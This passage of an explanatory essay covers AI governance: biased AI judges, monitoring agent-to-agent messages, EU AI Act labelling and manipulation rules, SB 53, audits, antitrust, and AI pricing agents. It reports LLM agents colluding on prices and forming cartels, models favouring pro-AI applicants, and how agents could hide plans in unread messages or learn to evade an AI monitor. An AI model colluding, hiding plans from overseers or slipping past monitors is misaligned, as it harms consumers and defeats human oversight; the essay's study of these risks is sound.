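Some AI judges also seem to favour people who approve of AI. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), most of the models tested preferred almost any version of a CV to one that expressed scepticism about AI, even though the sceptical version was professional and stressed verification and human oversight. All ten models in *BiasLab* (2026) rated AI-assisted hiring above hiring by people alone. AI-assisted hiring may be better, but a company whose hiring model marked down sceptics could end up with fewer of the people most likely to check what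 its AI was doing.

AI judges already influence which research gets published. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that 21% of peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, were almost entirely AI-generated. The researchers compared 9,000 of these with 9,000 human reviews and found that AI and human reviewers criticised and praised papers for different things. An author who received an AI review may not have known that their paper was judged by a different standard.

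### More messages than anyone can read

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and each writes a million words a day, mostly to other agents. Together they write 10 billion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so reading everything would take

10,000,000,000 / 120,000 ≈ 83,000

full-time readers. The company could check a random sample instead, but 100 readers would see only 0.12% of the messages. If the agents were planning something the company would want to stop, and mentioned it in 100 messages, the chance that a reader would see at least one of them is

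1 − (1 − 0.0012)^100 ≈ 11%.

If they mentioned it in 1,000 messages, the chance would be 70%. The reader would also have to recognise the plan from a single message, without seeing the rest of the exchange.

People don't need to read what agents write to each other if they can check the result another way. Anthropic did not have to trust the notes its agents left each other while proving Fermat's Last Theorem, because a computer could check the finished proof. Most work can't be checked like this. If two companies' agents negotiated a contract, a manager could read the contract without learning which better offers the agents had turned down, or why. This danger is mostly hypothetical for now, but it grows as people read fewer of the agents' messages.

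### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Transparency rules can reveal that someone is dealing with an AI, how a company built and tested a model, or what the company keeps private. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act mostly reveals the presence of AI. The article took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Companies must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and must tell them when a system is analysing their emotions. They must also disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video.

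Article 50 also requires developers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) describes a voluntary code for meeting the requirements. According to the law firm Reed Smith, European regulators have formally accepted the code as adequate.

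Published AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs a label, but according to Usercentrics, a company that sells compliance software, AI-assisted content is exempt if a person reviews it before publication. That makes sense if the editor compares an AI summary with its sources, but an editor who only checks the grammar would not notice what the summary had left out.

Several early studies suggested that labeling text as AI-written might make people more careful, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). In one, people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds because of it, so later experiments measured people's opinions before and after they read the arguments.

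In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. On average, the messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from chance, even though almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it. The study used little-known policies and described the AI as an expert, so a plainer label on a more familiar subject might have a different effect.

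In a more recent experiment, run just before Article 50 took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points, practically the same amount, with a prominent AI label based on the EU's design. The label added almost no information, because at least 98% of the people who had not seen it also knew they were talking to an AI.

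A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, the method it would use and an order to hide its goal. The effect fell to 6.3 points, and participants argued back more. Disclosure can therefore weaken persuasion without stopping it. In the earlier election experiments, chatbots also changed people's minds even though participants knew the chatbots would try. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which people were easy to persuade, and they warn that the effect of disclosure could fade as people get used to it.

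Participants who saw the instructions also disapproved more of the campaign and supported stronger penalties for it. This gives campaigns a good reason to hide or misreport what they tell their chatbots, so a disclosure rule would need someone to check that the disclosures were accurate and complete. Article 50 does not require companies to reveal their instructions. It could help a reader recognise AI-generated text in a news feed, but not discover what a summary had omitted. Grok's users already knew they were talking to an AI, so a label would not have helped them either.

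Article 50 also doesn't address biased AI judges or messages between agents. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems are more relevant to AI judges because they cover AI in employment and education, but EU legislators have postponed those rules until December 2027.

### Telling the public how a model was built and tested

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers how developers manage the dangers of their most powerful models. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

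SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protects employees who report serious dangers. These duties could uncover problems a company would rather hide. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that slanted millions of news summaries would be unlikely to meet that definition, even if it swayed an election, and an AI judge that turned down qualified applicants would not meet it. So a company could comply with SB 53 without publishing a system prompt or testing its model for political bias.

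The part of the law most relevant to agents' messages requires large developers to give the state government summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which could include agents escaping human control. But the state would receive the company's summary rather than the messages, and the company may not have read them either.

### Revealing what companies keep private

Outside researchers can usually study only the models they can use. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping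 a model internal does not make it safe.

Keeping a dangerous model from the public may be sensible, but it leaves outsiders with an outdated view of what AI can do. The persuasion experiments all used models that researchers could obtain. If an internal model were much better at persuasion, only its developer would know, and the developer could use it to write advertising or plan a lobbying campaign. Labels on public chatbots would not help outsiders detect this.

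Audits could help. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before the standards are settled.

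With full access, auditors could investigate all four problems by reading system prompts and the record of changes to them, inspecting the conversations in which a model had summarised the news, testing a hiring system, and searching agents' messages. Whether they do will depend on their contracts. A safety audit could easily leave out political slant, as SB 53 does. The companies will also choose and pay the auditors. Credit-rating agencies had a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high grades to risky mortgage investments and collected fees from the banks that sold them. And because the commitments are voluntary, a company could withdraw if an audit became embarrassing.

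### What AI-assisted auditing could add

Some auditing does not need a company's permission. An outside group could use AI to ask a chatbot thousands of questions every day and look for sudden changes in its answers. Suppose a chatbot normally mentions basic income in 1% of its answers about jobs and money, and a secret instruction raises this to 3%. If the group asked 1,000 questions on those topics each day, it would expect about 10 mentions before the change and 30 after, a jump far too big to be chance. It could catch an instruction like the one in the basic-income experiment on the first day, even if no user noticed anything.

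The group could test AI judges in much the same way, by submitting pairs of applications with the same facts but different authors. These tests would reveal a bias whether it came from an instruction or from training, which is a big advantage over publishing prompts.

A company could try to cheat an audit by giving less slanted answers to users it suspects are testers, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to pollute less in emissions tests than on the road. It could also slant answers for only some users, such as undecided voters in one region. To catch either tactic, auditors would need real conversations, either from volunteers or from the company's records.

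AI could also make it manageable to review agents' messages. If the average message is 200 words long, the 10,000 agents in the earlier example send 50 million messages a day. Suppose an AI auditor reads them all and wrongly flags one in 10,000. People would then have to check 5,000 false alarms, or a million words, which would take about eight full-time readers. If they had to read ten times as much text to understand each flagged message, it would take 83 readers, compared with the 83,000 needed to read every message without the auditor. This would work only if the auditor rarely missed a real problem, and agents that knew how it worked might learn to write messages it would not flag.

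Privacy is another obstacle, since companies and users have good reasons not to let strangers read everything on their computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that would have full access to private hardware, report only whether it had found a crime, and then erase its memories of everything else. Its code could be public so that both sides could check it. The inspector could protect trade secrets much better than a human auditor, who would remember them. It would be less useful for finding political slant, which is often legal and a matter of degree, and some of the evidence might be encrypted.

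People would also have to trust the auditor, and an AI auditor could have biases of its own. Using several models from different companies would help only if they made different mistakes. They might not, because in the studies of AI judges, models from rival companies preferred many of the same texts. An auditor that shared a chatbot's slant might fail to detect it.

Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that people would find it hard to verify even an honest AI's honesty. They think people without technical expertise could still rely on chains of trust. A trade union, a business group and a religious organisation, for example, might each ask experts it trusted to examine a different AI auditor. If all three auditors reported that an assistant was hiding news about electricity bills, most people would have a reason to believe them. Their agreement would mean much less if all three had learned from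 the same data, or if the company that ran the assistant had also built the auditors.

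## Would antitrust law limit the power of digital minds?

An audit might show that an assistant slants the news, but people could do little about it if every phone came with the same assistant and they had no rival to switch to. Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, exists to keep rivals in business. Courts and agencies already enforce it, and they could apply it to AI companies without first deciding whether digital minds are conscious.

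### What antitrust law forbids

American law forbids competitors from agreeing not to compete, for example by fixing prices or dividing up customers. It also forbids monopolisation, which means gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting rivals out. A company can lawfully become a monopoly by making a better product. *Biosupremacy* (Marks, 2021) cites the US Federal Trade Commission's definition of monopoly power as a long-term ability to raise prices or exclude competitors. Companies also may not merge if this would substantially reduce competition.

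An AI company could break any of these rules by agreeing with a rival on prices for their models, paying phone makers to keep other assistants off their phones, or buying the only company that makes a comparable model.

### The case for dividing control

A company that owned the best chips, the best models, and the phones and apps people use to reach those models could refuse to sell chips to a rival developer and keep that developer's assistant off its phones. If different companies owned the chips, the models, and the phones and apps, they would need each other's business. Dividing a country's digital work among several unrelated models would also prevent copies of any one model from halting the economy by stopping work together.

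Rivals would also reduce any one owner's political influence, because a slanted assistant would reach fewer voters. Users who noticed the slant could switch to a rival, so the company would have less power over them in Pettit's sense.

Marks, a law professor, thinks antitrust enforcers miss much of this power because they look at one market at a time. By 2021, enforcers had let five technology companies complete more than 600 acquisitions in 20 years. Marks is particularly concerned about conglomerate mergers, which join companies in different industries. When Google bought Fitbit, for example, it gained devices that measure people's heart rate and skin temperature and can send them messages. Google could use what it learned from the devices to influence their owners, then measure whether it had worked.

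Marks calls monopoly power over human behaviour "biosupremacy". To prevent it, Marks proposes that regulators block mergers that concentrate this kind of power, ban manipulative design and require "data silos", which would stop a company from using data from one market in another.

The persuasion experiments give little reason to think any company has such power yet. In the study by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of secret instructions hardly changed users' views on basic income. But some conglomerate mergers would be worrying even if AI were not very persuasive. A company that owned a popular assistant, a hiring platform and a news app could affect what people knew and whether they got a job, even if it had strong rivals in each market.

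### Whether antitrust can survive AI

Crane (2024) argues in *Antitrust After the Coming Wave* that AI and other new technologies will undermine four assumptions behind antitrust law. The first is that competitive markets are the best source of information about what people want and who can produce it efficiently. An AI might predict people's wants better than prices do, and might also shape them. The second is that companies need competition to give them good incentives because nobody can regulate human motives directly, but programmers can tell an AI what to aim for. The third is that an economy need not consist of giant firms, but AI can serve more and more customers at little extra cost. The fourth is that the law can police companies' conduct, which will be harder if AI finds new ways to collude or exclude rivals.

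Crane considers making the parts of a giant firm compete with each other, but expects this to be very difficult to enforce. Crane thinks governments are more likely to accept such firms as natural monopolies and regulate the goals of their AI, perhaps by ordering it to maximise social welfare and share the gains.

This would give enormous power to whoever wrote the official goal. It also assumes that an AI's goals are easy to know because someone has to state them. The instructions may be easy to read, but pricing experiments show that different models can behave very differently when given the same ones.

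### Coordination without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without communicating. If each expects a price cut to start a price war, none of them cuts. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is usually legal because antitrust law generally requires an agreement (Lee 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*).

Copies of one model may be unusually good at coordinating without communicating, because they tend to make the same choices. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet, and rewarded them for giving the same answer as a partner they could not contact. Two copies of the same model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made little difference. In *Tacit Coordination of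 Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) also found that models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups.

Software could collude even before language models existed. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple programs set prices and learn by trial and error. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the others punished it with a price war, then gradually returned to high prices. But programs like these need long and costly training.

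*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) showed that language models can keep prices high without being told to cooperate. The researchers had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no mention of cooperation. Prices rose above the competitive level. When the instructions stressed profit instead of mentioning that lower prices usually increase sales, total profits came close to those of a monopolist that owned both firms. When the researchers went back to earlier points in the experiment and replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, it set substantially higher prices. A 2026 version of the paper reports that the main findings hold for GPT-5.2.

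Lee tested markets with four sellers, using cheap models from four developers. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Each firm had a strong incentive to cheat, because cutting its price to 1.50 while the others charged 2.05 would raise its profit by about 70%. The last column of the table shows the firms' extra profit as a share of the extra profit they would have earned from perfect collusion.

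| Models setting the prices | Average price | Share of extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT firms made so little because they charged too much and lost customers, which left buyers worse off than under a monopoly. The market with one of each model was close to competitive, but its drop in earnings was no longer statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. Requiring rivals to use different models would also not reliably keep markets competitive, since Gemini and Claude earned more when competing with each other than either did when competing with copies of itself.

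Deciding whom to punish would also be hard. Every Gemini firm started at a price of 3.00, and its rivals settled slightly below that. In mixed markets, Gemini firms therefore earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek firms that followed them. A rule against leading prices upwards would miss the firms that gained most.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments that collusion was more fragile. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than the competitive price and three charged 36% more, but five charged only 3% more. Two copies charged only 7% more when one had less data than the other. These results support the usual antitrust remedies of keeping more sellers in the market and limiting the data they share.

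How a company sets up its model also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents kept prices high when they saw their rivals' past prices and chose a new price every round. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and updated their strategy only occasionally, moved towards the competitive price. Regulators would therefore have to test a pricing system as the company uses it, because they could not predict its behaviour from its instructions and the name of the model alone.

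These are small artificial markets, and most real sellers face changing costs and many more products. But Lee cites evidence from German petrol stations that adopted pricing software not based on a language model. In local markets with two stations, profit margins rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did.

Prosecutors would have a better case if the agents had discussed prices. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels, though nobody had told them to collude. Without such messages, a company could claim that its AI was only reacting to the market. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) show in theory that two sellers using the same model could drift into high prices, while occasional low-price recommendations gave them plausible deniability. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official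 quoted by Fish and colleagues, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Still, requiring a company to understand its pricing software is much easier than proving that the company made an agreement.

The same problem could affect information. If rival news assistants all ran on copies of one model, and every copy left out the same story, a reader who switched assistants would still not learn about it. The companies would not have agreed to hide the story, so there would be no cartel to prosecute.

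### Many copies, one firm

Antitrust law does not treat coordination within a single company as a cartel. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that a parent company and a subsidiary it fully owns cannot illegally conspire, because they have the same interests. In 2010 it said the test is whether an agreement joins independent centres of decision-making. A firm with a million digital workers is therefore a single actor, even if many of them discuss its prices with each other. This treatment seems right if the workers are willing servants, because their owner controls them all and is still subject to the rules on monopolisation.

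The rule fits less well when copies of one model work for different firms, or run firms of their own. Suppose self-determining copies set up a thousand companies, and all the copies wanted the same outcome. The companies would formally be competitors, but they might never compete, even without an agreement not to.

Regulators could respond by counting such companies as one when they measure how concentrated a market is. A standard measure adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. Ten firms with 10% each score

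10 × 10² = 1,000.

If six of them used the same model and counted as one firm, the score would be

60² + 4 × 10² = 4,000.

The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is above 1,800. But Lee's firms used identical copies of DeepSeek and still competed fairly hard, so regulators would need evidence that the copies in a particular market acted together. Limits on copying would be a more direct remedy.

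### The Google search case

The US government's case against Google shows how slowly antitrust works even when the government wins. The government sued in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search. According to the California Lawyers Association, Google's deals to be the default search engine with companies such as Apple, Samsung and Verizon had blocked the main ways for rivals to reach users.

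In September 2025, Judge Mehta banned Google from making exclusive deals but let it keep its Chrome browser and continue paying to be the default search engine (Tech Policy Press, *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*). The ban also covers Google's Gemini AI app. Google must share some of its data with competitors (Rinehart, 2025, *Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements*).

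Mehta wrote that "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case." According to the Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*, no witness at the first trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) explained that Mehta thought chatbots were not yet close to replacing search but might become "game changers", which was a reason to let the market work. Another reason, MLex reported, was that Google had not used Chrome or its Android operating system to break the law.

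Brennan (2025) objects in *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* that Google could use its search monopoly to dominate generative AI. The government had initially wanted Google to give up its stakes in rival AI companies. Judge Mehta was right that chatbots had brought new competition to search, but that competition matters little if one company controls both chatbots and search. His order makes such control harder, because Google can no longer require phone makers to carry only Gemini.

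The final judgment, from December 2025, set up a six-year framework, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). Both sides have appealed. The government wants the court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (July 2026). Google denies that it broke the law. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

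In September 2026 a second judge, Leonie Brinkema, refused to make Google sell parts of its advertising business, although Google had illegally maintained a monopoly there too. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that both judges found violations but left Google with its "competitive weapons". US enforcers have now lost all three attempts to break up major technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, though trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come.

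European regulators have moved earlier on AI. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Meta was unfairly keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp, and whether Google was using publishers' work in its AI answers on unfair terms. In January 2026 it opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms, to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. The Commission can impose duties on a company under this law without first proving that it monopolised a market. That could save years, which matters because a new kind of product can change the market between a trial and its remedy.

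### Competition could speed up the replacement of people

Breaking up an AI company could make its digital workers cheaper to hire without making them less productive. Suppose an AI worker costs $5 an hour to run, and a monopolist charges $25 because it makes most of its money from replacing expensive engineers. A clerk who earns $20 an hour keeps their job. If a court splits the monopolist into five competing companies and the price falls to $6, the clerk has to accept about $6 or find other work. In Jackson and Kanik's model, wages also fall more slowly under a monopoly.

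This is a poor reason to protect monopolies. The clerk would keep the job only as long as the monopolist found it profitable to charge $25, and everyone would pay more for whatever AI produced. The monopolist could also spend its profits on lobbying. But antitrust enforcement would need to come with taxes, public jobs or shared ownership to protect people's incomes as well as their choices.

Competition among companies adds to the pressure to replace people with AI. If one insurer replaces its claims staff and cuts its prices, the others may have to follow. They might all prefer to keep people in charge of refused claims, but an agreement to do so could itself break antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule against competitive bidding among engineers. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that Congress had already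 decided in favour of competition. AI developers that agreed to slow down for safety could face the same objection.

If antitrust law prevents companies from agreeing to require human review, legislators can require it by law or exempt certain agreements. American unions already have an antitrust exemption, so workers can bargain together over how their employers use AI. But an exemption for AI companies would need close supervision, because companies could also use an agreement to slow down AI development to keep prices high and newcomers out.

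Antitrust law is therefore most effective against domination by a single owner, provided that enforcers act before the owner is too powerful to challenge. It is less effective when many firms use the same model, because the copies may coordinate without any agreement or illegal exclusion. It cannot stop people as a group from becoming less useful, which could happen even in a perfectly competitive market with hundreds of AI companies.

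## Laws that protect human minds and human decisions

Some laws try to protect people from manipulation by AI and to ensure that a person decides who gets a loan or loses a job. Competition between AI companies guarantees neither. It gives people a choice of assistants, but every assistant on offer might manipulate its users. Supporters of these laws often appeal to cognitive liberty, the claimed right to control one's own thoughts and to be free of manipulation that bypasses judgement. Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, treats cognitive liberty as part of freedom of thought, which human rights treaties already protect and which includes a right to keep one's thoughts private.

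Protecting people's autonomy could mean freedom from manipulation, control over one's brain and the data that devices record from it, a right to have a person make important decisions, or freedom to live without implants or AI help and without being penalised for it. A law can protect one of these and neglect the rest. Even if a law kept someone's brain data private, a chatbot could still flatter them into giving up their savings, and they could still lose their job for refusing to wear a headset.

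### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI that uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if the technique also impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm, but the company need not have intended either the manipulation or its effects.

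A separate clause bans AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapy chatbot that pushes expensive medical products on people with cognitive disabilities.

The ban would probably not cover the kind of political persuasion that researchers have tested. Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks a voter out of supporting a tax on data centres, and a fifth of its claims are false. The guidelines exempt false statements that a model makes by mistake, provided its developer has warned users that this can happen. They also define harm as financial, physical or psychological, which does not include a changed vote. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that political targeting could affect citizens significantly without causing them significant harm. The limit is partly sensible, since a ban on changing votes through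 argument would ban ordinary political campaigning. But it leaves Article 5 much better at protecting individuals from injury than at protecting an electorate from a slanted assistant.

The ban took effect in February 2025, but its enforcement rules applied only from August 2026, and governments were still choosing the responsible authorities in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Those authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. In the same 2026 report, the Commission considered whether to ban more practices. It decided that AI-generated personas used for political messaging did not meet the threshold for a ban, and that it would keep monitoring AI companions and addictive design.

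Nobody seems to have enforced the AI Act's ban on manipulation yet. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic as the first enforcement test, but that investigation is not about manipulation. It concerns AI agents that hacked other firms, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

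The Digital Services Act, another European law, may do more about influence on whole populations. It bans manipulative interface design and requires the largest online services to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, including risks to elections. In August the EU put ChatGPT under the stricter rules for the largest services, the first AI chatbot to face them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). Regulators can ask how such a service affects voters without first finding a voter who was harmed.

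### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions, such as refusing a loan or firing a worker, that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the person speak to a human, give their side and contest the result.

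Courts have applied this right to companies that claimed a human was involved. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled for several Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw heavily on it. Otherwise the agency could have said the bank made the decision, even when the bank had simply followed the score.

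The right in Article 22 is unchanged for now, though the European Commission proposed weakening it in November 2025. The proposed rewrite would make it easier to justify automated decisions by pointing to a contract. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the deletion of this change from an early draft by the Council, which represents national governments (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council agreed its final position on the wider reform on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament also agrees on a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

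A right to a human decision could also slow the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Governments that must keep human officials to hear appeals still depend on people who can refuse an unjust order. The effect would be small if few people used the right, or if the officials could not overrule the software.

### Protecting the brain and its data

In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires the law to specially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then tested it with a headset he bought from the American company Emotiv, which records the brain's electrical signals through the scalp. He found that users with a free account could not export their own recordings, which Emotiv stored on its servers. Emotiv replied that Girardi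 had accepted its terms and that it anonymized the data before using it for research.

In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Girardi. It held that research on such data needed specific consent, ordered Emotiv to delete the recordings, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The ruling formally binds only the parties, and Congress had not passed a detailed law on neurotechnology when the court ruled. Chile's new general data protection law, due to take effect on 1 December 2026, also gives people rights against automated decisions.

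UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and require explicit consent. It also advises against using neurotechnology on children for non-medical purposes and warns employers against using it to monitor productivity. Governments can ignore the recommendation without penalty. The United States, where many neurotechnology companies are based, is due to leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

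These protections mostly concern what a device reads from the brain. Carter (2026), in *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap*, is more worried about devices that change what a person thinks. Singapore has strong regulators, but Carter finds that each would miss this problem. The data protection law treats brain signals as a way to identify someone, like a fingerprint. The medical regulator checks whether a device could injure its user, and the cybersecurity agency protects networks and physical systems. A headset that subtly made its wearer more willing to take risks might satisfy all three.

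Carter proposes treating the human mind as part of a country's critical infrastructure. That could get the problem more attention, but it might also give security agencies a reason to monitor people's brains, which is what cognitive liberty is supposed to prevent. It would be simpler to require medical regulators to test whether a device alters its user's judgement.

Brain-data laws also don't cover what people say and do, which is the most common source of information about their minds. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI could infer someone's inner thoughts and personality from public behaviour alone, so accurately that it would violate their privacy just by thinking about them. The EU bans one form of this, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

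### Companion chatbots and American consumer law

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It excludes ordinary customer service bots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. It must also have safeguards against showing them sexually explicit images.

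An earlier version of the bill would have stopped companions from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people playing slot machines, but legislators removed this provision before the bill passed. The final law addresses the worst dangers of companions but contains little about how they influence adults' opinions or spending.

People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation without waiting for a regulator to act. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that New York and Connecticut also have laws on AI companions. So far, the best-known penalties have come from older laws. Mills lists settlements in five wrongful-death cases and a €5 million GDPR fine that Italy imposed on the companion app Replika, partly because it did not check users' ages properly.

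The United States has no general ban on manipulation by AI. Radsch objects that American companies have no duty to make AI agents loyal to their users. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can instead use its older power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they assess their companion chatbots' effects on children.

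A broader investigation began in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and change how it designs its models. Although the reported subjects are safety and privacy, the documents could also show whether a company knew its model was manipulating people.

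### The freedom to refuse

Few laws protect people who want to live without implants or AI help. Wisconsin banned forced microchip implants in 2006, and several other American states have similar laws. But employers rarely need to force anyone. Suppose a warehouse pays 20% more to workers who wear a headset that tracks their attention. Wearing it is a choice at first, but once most workers wear one, the company may raise its targets to match their output, and anyone who refuses the headset will miss those targets.

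Laws on genetic information are a possible model for protecting brain data. American employers generally may not ask for a worker's genetic data or use it in decisions about hiring and pay, even if the worker would agree to share it. A similar rule for brain data would remove the pressure to hand it over. It is harder to protect someone who refuses an implant or AI assistant that makes people better at their jobs, since the employer would have to pay the same for less work. A more realistic goal would be to guarantee access to essentials, so that people could still see a doctor, open a bank account or vote without using an AI.

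### Defences against much more persuasive AI

Bostrom and Shulman propose further safeguards in case AI becomes extremely persuasive. They would restrict the deployment of such abilities until society had more precise defences. People might then interact with a very persuasive AI only through a special interface, or with the help of a guardian AI that works for one person and screens what other AIs say to them.

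They do not define extreme persuasion. If it meant being more persuasive than the best human debaters, the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026 would already qualify. But the ability to produce relevant facts quickly, which helps make an AI persuasive, also makes it a good tutor, so limiting particular uses would be easier to defend than limiting the ability. For example, the law could stop companies from selling political persuasion inside a companion app. Even this would be hard to enforce against people who ran their own models.

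A simple special interface could limit an AI's responses to human speed and length and show the source of each claim. The same limits on speed and length removed AI's lead over coached debaters.

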